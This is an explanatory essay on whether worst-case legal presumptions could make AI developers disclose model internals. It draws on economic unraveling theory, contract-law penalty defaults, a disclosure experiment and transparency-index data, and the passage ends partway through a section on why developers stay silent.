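# Can worst-case defaults for undisclosed information push AI developers to reveal how their models are built?

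## What information is at issue, and what would a worst-case default change?

A worst-case default is a legal rule that assumes the answer least favourable to whoever holds undisclosed information, until they show otherwise. Tax offices apply a familiar version when they disallow an expense because the taxpayer has no receipt. If an AI developer did not disclose how it built a model, the model would fall under the rules for the most dangerous model the developer might have built. The idea is appealing because regulators, courts, customers and authors all have reasons to ask how the leading models were built, and the companies that know publish little.

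The information at issue is a model's *internals*, meaning its architecture, size, training data, training methods, and the computing power used to train it. Each needs its own explanation, because a rule that leads developers to disclose one may not lead them to disclose the others.

### What the internals are, and who wants them

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, interconnected processing units. Their behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that, during training on a very large number of examples, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections (the *weights*) when the model makes mistakes.

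The *architecture* is the kinds of layers a network has and how they connect. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a scorecard of 100 items that AI companies might publish, notes that developers have moved away from the original transformer design, so a high-level description now leaves out a good deal. Researchers want the details so they can understand and reproduce results, and rivals want them too.

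*Size* usually means the number of parameters, the numbers (mostly weights) set during training. It roughly indicates what a model costs to run and, less reliably, what it can do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that disclosed parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but warns that this probably understates the real growth because the frontier laboratories no longer report theirs.

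*Training data* is the text, images, code and other material a model learns from, and more people have a personal stake in it than in any of the other internals. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, names copyright holders, privacy advocates and critical researchers, who want to verify whether a developer respected their interests, and customers who are choosing between systems. The sums at stake can be large. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Training data also takes the most detail to describe. Of the 34 items in the Transparency Index about how a model is made, 20 concern data, including where it came from, whether the developer crawled, licensed or generated it, how the developer filtered it, and how much there was.

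*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations performed in training. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024) explains that regulators like this measure because compute depends on physical chips. Data, algorithms and finished models are harder to control because people can easily copy and share them. A compute threshold is also a simple way to decide which models deserve scrutiny. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of California's governor, call such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". Training compute matters to the wider public too. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, argues that outsiders can't judge how fast AI will advance without knowing how much recent progress came from more compute, which is limited by chips and electricity, and how much came from better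 know-how, which isn't.

*Training methods* are the stages of training and what the developer rewards at each. A long first stage (pre-training) typically teaches the model to predict text, and later stages (post-training) make it useful, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training, and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. A regulator who knew only a model's size would therefore miss a growing part of what makes it capable. Releasing the training code discloses the methods most completely. By Stanford HAI's count, developers did not release this code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

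This list leaves out plenty of useful information, such as safety test results, security incident reports and figures on who uses a model. These are not internals, because they describe what a model does and what happens to it rather than how the developer built it. The legal scholar Marco Almada offers one reason to want internals anyway. *Governing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence* (Almada, 2023) points out that technical explanations of a model's decisions can be manipulated, and argues that disclosure about how people develop and use a system leaves much less room for manipulation.

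### GPT-4 and the reasons for silence

The best-known refusal to disclose internals came in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) runs to 98 pages and covers exam results, languages and risks at length, but it has only a few sentences on how OpenAI made the model. GPT-4 was a "Transformer-style model" that OpenAI trained to predict text, using publicly available and licensed data, and then refined with human feedback. The company declined to give further details about the internals (architecture, size, dataset construction, compute and training method) or the hardware.

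OpenAI gave two reasons for its secrecy about GPT-4, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told the reporter Jeremy Kahn that the secrecy was primarily about competition, because OpenAI did not want rivals to replicate the model quickly. Safety would become a reason to limit such information later, as models grew more capable, according to Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says …*.

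If Sutskever's account was right, OpenAI's silence was no sign that the withheld facts were bad. A company with a safe model and valuable methods would have kept just as quiet. But outsiders could not tell that company from one hiding bad facts, and a worst-case default would treat the two alike.

Withholding this kind of information looked unusual in 2023 but has since become normal. Wan and colleagues found that the average company's transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, with training data and training compute among the most opaque topics. Some of that fall may reflect a new list of questions and several newly scored companies. AI21 Labs provides clearer evidence, because it published its training compute (6 × 10²³ operations) for the 2024 edition but not for 2025. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, looked at a timeline of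 the leading models in December 2026 and found none whose developer had reported its training compute.

### Four ways to obtain the information

The simplest approach is to let the developer decide what to disclose. *Voluntary disclosure* produces information, some of it new, but the developer picks the subject. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its compute among uses. The figures are interesting, but Anthropic chose which ones to publish, and a copyright holder would learn nothing from them.

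A *plain duty to disclose* takes that choice away. The law lists what the developer must publish or file, and a regulator can fine a developer that doesn't comply. California and the European Union already require summaries of training data. But somebody has to notice the failure, prove it and collect the fine, and the regulator may still not have the information after the developer pays.

An *inspection power* lets officials or appointed auditors look for themselves. It is the only one of the four that does not depend on the developer's own account, and it demands the most of the state. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues judged that no US agency then had the position or the resources to audit AI systems. They add that disclosure rules face a milder version of this problem, because an agency needs expertise to know what to ask for and to verify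 what it gets.

Under a *worst-case default*, a developer may legally withhold information, but the regulator then assumes the worst about whatever is missing. The regulator does not have to prove a breach or send inspectors to find the missing fact, because the burden of proof moves to the developer. Lawyers call this a *rebuttable presumption*, a fact that a court or regulator takes as true until the other side disproves it.

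A worst-case default also differs from a flat fine, which penalizes every silent developer equally. The default heavily penalizes a silent developer whose true answer is mild, but adds no penalty for one whose true answer is the worst, because disclosure would have led to the same treatment. Developers with the best news are therefore the first to feel pressure to disclose. Economists have an argument, known as unraveling, that this pressure then spreads to nearly everyone else.

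In practice the four mix. A default usually needs some inspection behind it, or developers could escape the presumption by lying.

### The parts of a default

Suppose a country sorts AI models into three risk classes by training compute. Models that took fewer than 10²³ operations to train go into Class 1, and their developers only have to register them. Models between 10²³ and 10²⁵ go into Class 2, which requires a safety plan. Models above 10²⁵ go into Class 3, the strictest. If a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, the model goes into Class 3.

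| Part of the default | What the drafter has to settle | The invented rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | What counts as silence? | The regulator has no compute figure on the day of release |
| Presumption | What does the regulator take as true? | Training took more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Consequence | What follows from that? | Class 3: an outside audit before release, then yearly inspections |
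| Rebuttal | What evidence undoes it? | Records of chip-hours and chip speed, signed off by an auditor |

The condition that triggers a worst-case default is harder to write than it looks. OpenAI said that some of GPT-4's training data was public and some was licensed. If any statement about the data were enough to avoid the default, a sentence like that would suffice, and the rule would achieve almost nothing.

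A worst-case default is easy to write for compute, because compute is measured on a scale with a worst end. Other internals have no such scale. For architecture, it is unclear what the worst possible case would be. For training data, the drafter would have to presume a particular fact, such as that the developer trained the model on a certain author's books.

The pressure to disclose depends on the consequences of being placed in Class 3. If the only consequence were an extra form, most developers would fill it in and keep their secrets, whereas a ban on release would come close to forcing them to disclose.

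A developer can rebut the default with little documentation, as a real case shows. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, publishes the model's training compute in a section that also classifies the model under the EU's AI Act. Pre-training took about 235,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, at a sustained rate of 65.52 trillion operations per second per chip. Multiplying the hours by 3,600 seconds and by that rate gives about 5.5 × 10²² operations, and the later stages bring the total to 5.7 × 10²². Under the invented rule, that puts the model in Class 1. Had its developers disclosed nothing, it would have been put in Class 3. An auditor could check both the hours and the speed against the data centre's records.

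The developer has the figure on file, but a regulator that had to estimate it might not be able to tell which class a model belongs in. The research group Epoch AI makes such estimates from known hardware or from a model's architecture and data, or, if those are unavailable, from its performance on tests. These estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more, as Bachler notes. If an estimate of 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which falls in Class 2, were off by a factor of 30 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 × 10²² to 6 × 10²⁵. That range covers part of Class 1, all of Class 2 and part of Class 3. For about half of the models in the database that Ritchie discusses, researchers cannot produce even an estimate.

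### Who receives the answer

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask who companies should publish information about AI for, and which decisions it should inform. Designing a worst-case default includes choosing its audience, and there are three main candidates.

Disclosure *to the public* reaches everyone, including competitors, and companies resist it most. It serves researchers, customers and authors who don't yet know whether they have a complaint. Disclosure *to a regulator in confidence* reaches a few officials who aren't allowed to share it. They can use it to decide which class a model belongs in without the public learning anything more. Compute figures are already handled in a similar way. Ritchie observes that companies have to know theirs for regulatory reporting, yet hardly anyone outside the companies and a handful of regulators can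 see them. Disclosure *to a court* happens within a dispute and covers only the question at issue, such as whether a developer trained on the books of the author suing it. A judge can restrict who else sees the evidence.

In 2023, OpenAI refused to publish GPT-4's details but said it planned to share more of them with selected third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It objected to making the details public, so it would have objected much less to a default that required only a confidential filing.

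The invented rule works through a confidential filing too. If the developers of a model like EngGPT2 filed their figure, the regulator would learn only how much compute training used. The public would learn at most that the model was in Class 1, and so that training took fewer than 10²³ operations. Neither would learn anything about the data, the architecture or the methods. If the regulator accepted an auditor's certificate that the total was below the threshold, it would not learn the figure either.

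Two questions therefore determine whether worst-case defaults could get developers to reveal how they build AI models. The first is whether developers would disclose information or stay silent and accept the presumption and its consequences. The second is whether those who did disclose would reveal their models' internals or only enough to lift the presumption.

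## Why might silence force a developer to disclose?

Around 1980, economists worked out that a firm might publish unflattering facts about itself, even when no law required it to, because people would assume something worse if it kept quiet. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists write about their research, illustrates the idea with restaurant hygiene grades. A restaurant with an A will post it. Diners who see no grade can therefore rule out an A, so a restaurant with a B does better to post its grade than to let them suspect a C. Restaurants with a C then face the same choice, and this process, called unraveling, continues down to those with the worst grade, which have nothing to gain by posting it.

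Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, made an early version of the argument for investors who bid for a company's shares. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, extended it to sellers who know more than their customers about their products. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave a version for any interested party who chooses what to tell a decision-maker, and used a regulated firm facing its regulator as an example. The argument therefore needs little extension to cover AI developers.

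### The argument in numbers

Suppose every AI developer has a risk score, r, from 0 for the safest to 100 for the most dangerous. Each developer knows its own score, but the regulator knows only that scores are spread evenly over the range. The regulator imposes a burden of audits, paperwork and delays on each developer, equal to the score it believes the developer has. Disclosure is free, and any false score would be detected. For now the law contains no default, so the burden on a silent developer equals the average score the regulator expects silent developers to have.

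If all developers are silent, the regulator can do no better than assume a score of 50 for each of them. This benefits a developer with a score of 90, but one with a score of 20 could cut its burden by 30 by proving its score. Every developer below 50 has a reason to disclose. Once they do, the developers that are still silent have scores between 50 and 100, with an average of 75, so the regulator now assumes 75. A developer with a score of 60, which was better off silent when the regulator assumed 50, now bears 15 more than it would if it disclosed.

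| Round | Scores of the silent developers | Burden on silence | Who discloses next | Share still silent afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 to 100 | 50 | Everyone below 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 50 to 100 | 75 | 50 to 75 | 25% |
| 3 | 75 to 100 | 87.5 | 75 to 87.5 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 87.5 to 100 | 93.75 | 87.5 to 93.75 | 6.25% |
| 7 | 98.4 to 100 | 99.2 | 98.4 to 99.2 | 0.8% |

Each round halves the silent group. After n rounds, every developer with a score below 100 − 100/2ⁿ has disclosed. The process stops only at 100, where a developer bears the same burden whether it discloses or not.

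The rounds make the logic easier to follow, but they don't have to actually happen. Grossman stresses that buyers need no past experience with a seller, because they can infer what silence means from the seller's motives. The argument also doesn't require many competing firms. Grossman thought it fairly obvious that good sellers in a competitive market would distinguish themselves from bad ones, and found it remarkable that a monopolist would disclose too. This matters for AI, where only a few companies build the leading models. With a single developer, the even spread of scores describes the regulator's uncertainty about that one company, and the calculation gives the same result.

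### The general proof

The same result holds when scores are not evenly spread. The regulator cannot tell silent developers apart, so it gives them all the same burden, equal to their average score. If their scores differ, at least one developer is below the average, and disclosing would reduce its burden to its own score. Developers with different scores therefore cannot all stay silent if each acts in its own interest.

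Developers who stay silent must therefore all have the same score, and that score must be 100. If silence carried a burden of 80, for example, every developer with a score above 80 would stay silent, and the silent group would again contain different scores.

Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, point out that the argument shows both that full disclosure can last once everyone expects it and that no other outcome can. Any group of silent developers has a member that would rather disclose. If that weren't so, developers and regulators could settle into silence that nobody had a reason to break.

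Milgrom had to set aside one exception. If a buyer has decided to ignore whatever the salesman says, the salesman has no reason to say anything informative, and neither gains by changing course alone. Milgrom called this unnatural, since a buyer would be unlikely to ignore precise and relevant facts. The exception is easier to imagine with a regulator. If an agency treats every model alike, because its rules require it or because it has no staff to read the filings, developers have no reason to tell it anything.

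### Vague answers

So far we have assumed that each developer either proves its exact score or says nothing. Real companies have many options in between. For example, a developer with a score of 60 could truthfully say that its score is "no higher than 80".

Grossman's example is a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie about it. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the box has no label, the buyer should assume it is empty.

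The same reading applies to risk, except that the regulator assumes the highest score the statement allows. A developer that says its risk score is no higher than 80 should expect the regulator to treat it as 80, because a developer with a score of 79 would have said 79. Likewise, a developer that says "between 20 and 70" should expect to be treated as a 70. Developers that expect this reading gain nothing by being vague and might as well give the exact figure.

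Milgrom's proof covers silence, vague statements and exact ones all at once. In terms of the risk scores, it has three steps:

1. No developer bears a burden above its true score, because it could always disclose that score exactly.
2. A regulator that understands how developers choose their statements is right on average, so the average burden equals the average score, which is 50.
3. If nobody's burden is above their score and the two averages are equal, nobody's burden can be below their score either.

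Every developer therefore bears exactly its own score, and vague statements have hidden nothing that affects the burden.

Unraveling brings out only the differences that change how the developer is treated. Grossman assumes that buyers would pay a different price for each level of quality. If two levels fetched the same price, the seller would have no reason to say which one it had. Grossman could ignore such ties because a buyer who would pay the same for either level does not care which it is. But a law that sorts models into classes creates ties on purpose. Under the invented three-class rule, EngGPT2's developers would gain by proving that their model belonged in Class 1. They would gain nothing more by also proving its exact training compute, because the researchers who might care a great deal about that figure do not set the burden.

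Companies can also disclose selectively. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman whose chart shows one furnace costing less over its lifetime than some competing models. A wary customer would wonder about the competitors missing from the chart. In the earlier paper, Milgrom showed that when a customer has time for only a few facts, the salesman may pick the most flattering ones, and the customer may assume that everything left out is no better than the least flattering fact shown. By this logic, a regulator that could read only five of a developer's twenty test results would receive the best five. It would know, without seeing the other fifteen, that none was better than the worst of those five.

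### What the argument takes for granted

If unraveling worked for AI as it does in theory, only developers with the worst possible answers would stay silent about their models' internals. In practice, developers commonly stay silent, as OpenAI did about GPT-4, so some of the theory's assumptions must not hold for AI.

| Assumption | How it could fail for an AI developer | Where it is put to the test |
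| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure is free | Auditors charge fees, and rivals copy what they read | *What if statements about training are costly to check?* and *What if the details are valuable secrets?* |
| Outsiders can verify statements | A list of data sources may be accurate but incomplete | *What if statements about training are costly to check?* |
| Everyone knows that the developer has the information | The developer may not have recorded where all its data came from | *What if the developer does not know the answer?* |
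| Everyone agrees which answers are worse | No architecture is plainly the worst | *Would developers answer with internals or with something less revealing?* |
| Outsiders assume the worst about silence | Customers may not notice what is missing | *Do firms disclose when no rule presumes the worst?* |

**Free disclosure.** Grossman said that the theorem does not hold when disclosure is costly. Even a small cost matters near the top of the scale. A developer with a score of 98 can save at most 2 by disclosing, so a cost of 3 is enough to keep it quiet. The most dangerous developers therefore have the least to gain by disclosing, even though a regulator would most like to hear from them.

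Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check on a scale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to check. A figure for training compute is rather like the diamond's weight, while a claim to have filtered the training data carefully is closer to the doctor's claim. Grossman adds that when a statement is easy to check, an honest seller would back it with a guarantee, so buyers can treat any such statement without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing.

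Milgrom's model also assumes that the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", which he calls an extreme form of verification. Outsiders would need this kind of verification for training data, because an author who wants to know whether a developer trained on a particular book learns little from a list of other books it used.

When it is impractical to describe or check quality, a seller can instead offer a warranty on the result, in Grossman's account. For example, a lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss doesn't have to explain every past case. If the seller's quality alone determines the chance of a bad result, and everyone can see whether one has happened, a seller that offers less than full cover reveals that its quality is low. An AI developer could similarly agree to pay for any harm its model caused. That might reassure the public,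 but it would reveal nothing about the architecture or the training data.

This reasoning assumes an informed developer. In the apple example, the buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples. If the seller might not have counted them, the buyer can no longer conclude from a missing label that the box is empty.

**Agreement about what is worse.** In the running example, every developer wants the regulator to believe that its score is low. Ali and colleagues instead study cases in which the party with the information gains nothing by revealing it fully. Suppose a shop knows only that a buyer values a product at between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely. If the product costs the shop nothing to supply, its best single price is $50. A buyer who values the product at $80 and says nothing pays $50 and is $30 better off. If the buyer proves the true value, the shop charges $80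 and the buyer gains nothing. Ali and colleagues find that such settings allow many stable outcomes, from full disclosure to none.

AI developers also face several audiences at once. A high compute figure could put a model in a stricter regulatory class but impress investors, so no single interpretation of silence is the worst for the developer with both audiences.

Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude in the model as one of "extreme skepticism". This requires strategic thinking and knowledge as well as suspicion. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked whether competition between informants brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a decision-maker may not need competition if it thinks strategically and is well informed about which facts matter and what the informants want. If it lacks these advantages, competition generally can't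 make up for them, though it can help when the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed.

A regulator may know what developers want and still not know which facts matter. Grossman makes a similar point about houses, which can have so many defects that a buyer doesn't know what to ask. The buyer learns nothing from a seller's silence on a question nobody thought of. Grossman saw this as the apparent benefit of a law that makes sellers disclose any important defect they know of. A regulator that has never heard of a new training method is in the same position as the house buyer.

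### Scepticism as a belief and scepticism as a rule

Grossman used the theorem to argue against compulsory disclosure. If disclosure costs nothing, sellers will volunteer the information and a law adds nothing. A broad law could do harm, because buyers who suffer a loss can sue and search the seller's records for something it failed to mention. Sellers then protect themselves by disclosing far too much, and the important facts get lost. Grossman urged "extreme caution" about this policy conclusion because it might not hold when disclosure is costly.

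A worst-case default makes sense only if the theorem partly fails. If every regulator, customer and court already assumed the worst about a silent developer and acted on that assumption, the law would not need to impose it. The case for a default is that they do not assume the worst, or that their suspicions have no consequences for the developer.

In the theorem, the regulator is sceptical because it has worked out that a safer developer would have spoken, so it believes the silent one is dangerous. A default of this kind instead requires the regulator to treat the silent developer as if it had a certain score, whatever anyone believes.

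Call the burden that the law attaches to silence D, and the developer's cost of disclosing c. A developer that discloses bears r + c in total, and a silent one bears D. It therefore discloses when

r + c ≤ D.

The inequality does not depend on what outsiders think. If D is 100 and disclosure is free, a developer with a score of 90 saves 10 by disclosing, even if the regulator doesn't know about unraveling and no safer developer has disclosed first. The default gives developers a reason to disclose directly, without a chain of inferences, so it requires much less of everyone involved.

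A fixed default also has a drawback, because it does not adjust as developers disclose. When the regulator draws its own conclusions, the burden on silent developers rises from 50 to 75 and beyond as the safer ones disclose. If the law sets D at 50, the burden stays at 50, so developers with scores below 50 disclose and those above it stay silent permanently. A developer with a score of 90 then legally bears a burden of only 50. A middling default is therefore worse than none when disclosure is free and the regulator is properly sceptical.

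The presumption can also be false, and everyone may know it. Suppose D is 100 and disclosure adds 10 to every developer's burden. Developers with scores up to 90 disclose. A developer with a score of 92 stays silent, because its burden would be 102 if it disclosed and is 100 if it doesn't. The silent developers now have scores between 90 and 100, so the regulator would estimate 95 for each of them, but the law makes it act as if each score were 100. In the theorem, by contrast, the regulator's beliefs about the silent group are correct on average.

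Customers and investors are not bound by the default and can draw their own conclusions from silence. If they know that disclosure costs every developer 10, they can infer that any silent developer has a score of 90 or more. If costs differ, silence is harder to interpret. A developer with a score of 45 and trade secrets worth 60 would also keep quiet under a default of 100, and outsiders could not tell it from a developer with a score of 99. Outsiders faced this problem with GPT-4 if OpenAI kept quiet mainly because of its competitors.

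A default therefore removes only one of the assumptions in the table, the need for a sceptical audience. Disclosure still has a cost, c. Somebody still has to check the developer's answer, and a developer that does not know its score still cannot prove it.

### The penalty default in contract law

Contract law has an older version of this idea. When a contract leaves a gap, courts usually fill it with the term that most parties would have chosen, which saves people the trouble of writing it down. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that the law should sometimes choose a term that the parties would not want. They called this a *penalty default*. Its purpose is to make people state their own terms, and in doing so reveal information to each other or to the courts.

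American law on the sale of goods provides a simple example. If a contract leaves out the price, a court can supply a reasonable one, but if it leaves out the quantity, the court will generally not enforce it, which amounts to presuming a quantity of zero. Buyers and sellers who want an enforceable contract therefore have a reason to write the quantity down.

Ayres and Gertner's best-known example is closer to the AI case, because one side knows something that the other does not. In the English case *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft for repair, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, reasoning that the millers had not told the carrier that the mill could not run without the shaft. Under this rule, customers who would suffer unusually large losses from a delay have a reason to say so in advance.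 The carrier can then take more care or charge more. Customers with ordinary losses can stay silent, because the default already suits them.

Like the developer, the millers speak up if the loss they would otherwise bear is greater than the cost of speaking. That cost includes any increase in the carrier's price. Ayres and Gertner recognised that people sometimes withhold information to get a better deal, even when sharing it would make the contract more valuable overall.

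Contract law is less strict than a worst-case default in that the parties can replace a default with almost any term they both accept, whereas an AI developer can escape the presumption only by proving a favorable fact. But in both settings, people need to disclose only enough to lift the default. The millers in Hadley v. Baxendale had to tell the carrier that the mill would stop without its shaft, but not how the mill worked.

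## Do firms disclose when no rule presumes the worst?

In most markets, a firm that stays silent is penalized only if its audience thinks worse of it for doing so. Firms tend to publish their good news and withhold much of the rest. The clearest evidence on why they can do this without being penalized comes from laboratory experiments, where researchers could make disclosure free, rule out lying, and tell everyone that the sender had the information.

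### A guessing game with 324 players

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, turned the theory into a simple game. In each round, a computer drew a number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it only to one player, the sender, who could report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number, in steps of one half. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was to the true number. Senders earned more the higher the receiver guessed, whatever the true number was. A 5 was therefore the best news and a 1 the worst, the reverse of the risk score in the running example.

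If unraveling worked perfectly, every sender with a 2 or more would report it, and a receiver who heard nothing would guess 1.

The players, mostly undergraduates, each played 45 rounds in anonymous, changing pairs. One group of 114 kept the same role throughout and never learned a silent sender's number. A second group of 120 also got no feedback but switched roles at random. The remaining 90 switched roles and, after every round, learned the true number, whether the sender had reported it, and what the receiver had guessed. The percentages below come from the paper's 2018 revision.

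| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
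| Average true number after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |

So unraveling was only partial. Senders with a 4 or 5 almost always reported their number, but more than half of those with a 2 stayed silent. Across the whole experiment, senders with a 2 earned more on average by staying silent, because receivers guessed too high when senders reported nothing.

Receivers were mostly responsible for the mistake. When senders in the fixed-role group were asked afterwards what receivers had guessed after silence, they said 2.27 on average, which was almost exactly right. In every group, more than 85% of senders' decisions fitted their beliefs. Receivers who got no feedback thought that only about 27% of senders with a 2 had reported it, when about 42% had, so they overestimated how likely a silent sender was to have a 2 or a 3. When the experimenters multiplied the payoffs by ten, receivers still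 lost about the same share of their possible earnings. A version with ten numbers and 84 new players produced the same pattern.

On the running example's scale, a 5 becomes a risk score of 0 and a 1 becomes 100. The fixed-role receivers treated silent senders as if they scored 69. The silent senders' true average was 82, and it would have been 100 under full unraveling. An audience like this would assign a developer with a score of 75 a score 6 points lower if it stayed silent.

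Repeated feedback lowered the receivers' average guess after silence from 2.19 in the first 15 rounds to 1.50 in the last 15, when the true average was 1.46. In the two groups without it, the average guess stayed above 2. Jin and colleagues describe the feedback group as converging on the theory's prediction. That seems slightly overstated for the senders, because a third of those with a 2 were still silent in the last five rounds, though that is a third of only 36 cases. In the abstract of the published version, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) write that many receivers are insufficiently sceptical "in the absence of repeated feedback".

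After the 45 rounds, the experimenters showed players in the two role-switching groups how often senders had reported each number, then had them play five more rounds. Receivers' guesses didn't fall. The researchers' earlier article for VoxEU had recommended this sort of summary as a realistic policy because it had seemed to work in the 2015 version of the study. If the later result is right, publishing statistics on who discloses will not do much to make an audience sceptical. Receivers in the experiment learned by repeatedly finding out what a particular silent sender had been hiding.

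The players were undergraduates playing for about $27, and a more practised audience, such as banks or regulators, might do better. Jin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey in which unraveling did occur when buyers competed at auction for assets whose quality only the seller knew. People can evidently make the inference in some settings. But the guessing game was about as simple as a disclosure problem can be, and most players who received no feedback still got it wrong.

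### Restaurants, groceries and films

Firms in real markets also disclose selectively. According to Jin and colleagues, most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless they have to, even when the city sends them a scorecard ready to put on the door. Most groceries carried no nutritional information until the law required it. Jin and colleagues also cite Mathios's study of salad dressings and Jin's earlier study of American health plans, where voluntary disclosure fell well short of complete. They add Luca and Smith's finding that lower-ranked business schools were less likely to show their ranking on their websites.

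Films come closest to the laboratory game. Studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first, and Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found that these films tend to be weaker. Anyone can notice that a film has no reviews, but the data suggest that audiences don't fully work out that it is likely to be worse.

Field evidence shows when firms stay silent, but rarely why. In their 2010 review, Dranove and Jin sorted the explanations into two groups: the circumstances of the sale, such as what disclosure costs and how much customers already know, and the seller's strategy. For example, a firm with good news may keep quiet because, if it publishes a figure now and stops when the figure gets worse, it will have to explain why. An AI developer that expects to release a new model every few months might well think this way about its training compute.

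### How much AI developers disclose

For AI, the best record of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times. A company earns one point for each item it discloses about its main model, whether the information is worrying or reassuring. In the 2025 edition, two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then contest its scores or publish more information.

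| Edition | Companies | Items | Source of the information | Average | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | The original 100 | The researchers searched public material | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The same 100 | Companies filed reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 55 new, 36 revised, 9 unchanged | 7 companies filed reports; the researchers compiled 6 | 41 | 95 |

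The averages aren't directly comparable. Scores rose in 2024 in large part because the researchers asked companies for reports, which led each company to publish new information on 16.6 items on average. In 2025 only seven of the 23 companies they approached agreed to file, and the reports the researchers compiled themselves scored about half as high as the companies' own. The questions also became harder. Earlier editions gave a point for describing a model's capabilities, even as vaguely as "text generation", while the new edition required a list of the capabilities the developer had specifically trained for.

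These objections don't explain all of the fall. Wan and colleagues found that seven of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions scored lower in 2025. OpenAI fell from 49 to 35, Meta's score roughly halved, and Mistral fell from 55 to 18, although it was one of the companies that stopped filing their own reports. Harder questions can't be the whole explanation, because IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. xAI and the image company Midjourney had the lowest scores, at 14 each.

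A few companies also stopped answering questions they had answered before. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute and the size of its training data, which it had put at 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) in 2024. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, which it had previously identified as Microsoft Azure.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) avoids the problem of changing questions by applying the same 24 of the 2025 items, all about pretraining, to 41 releases of models that anyone can download. It compares releases with their predecessors in the same family. Disclosure fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed level in seven. The report on Meta's first Llama model named its data sources and the share each contributed, but later Llama reports gave only broader descriptions. The study covers a selection of releases and no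 closed models such as GPT or Claude, so it is evidence of a drift toward less disclosure only among the more open developers.

Companies scored lowest on disclosing how they made their models, earning an average of 9.2 out of 34 points. Half earned six or fewer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

| Subject | Average share of points, 2025 |
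| --- | --- |
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% |
| Compute, including energy and hardware | 26% |
| How the developer acquired the data | 31% |
| Basic facts about the model, including size and architecture | 38% |
| Release practices | 69% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |

Only IBM and Writer published the compute used for the final training run. Other counts give similar results. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, gives 39 models an average transparency score of 11.5% for compute and energy, though architecture is among the better-documented subjects. None of the sixteen notable open releases listed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

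The Index shows some of the same selective disclosure as the guessing game. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published those results at release.

### Three explanations for the silence

**Customers may not assume the worst when a developer stays silent.** The laboratory receivers got better at this only when they saw the hidden number after every round. Chatbot users get no such feedback about how the model was built. They can tell when an answer is wrong, but they don't find out which books the developer trained on unless a lawsuit reveals it years later.

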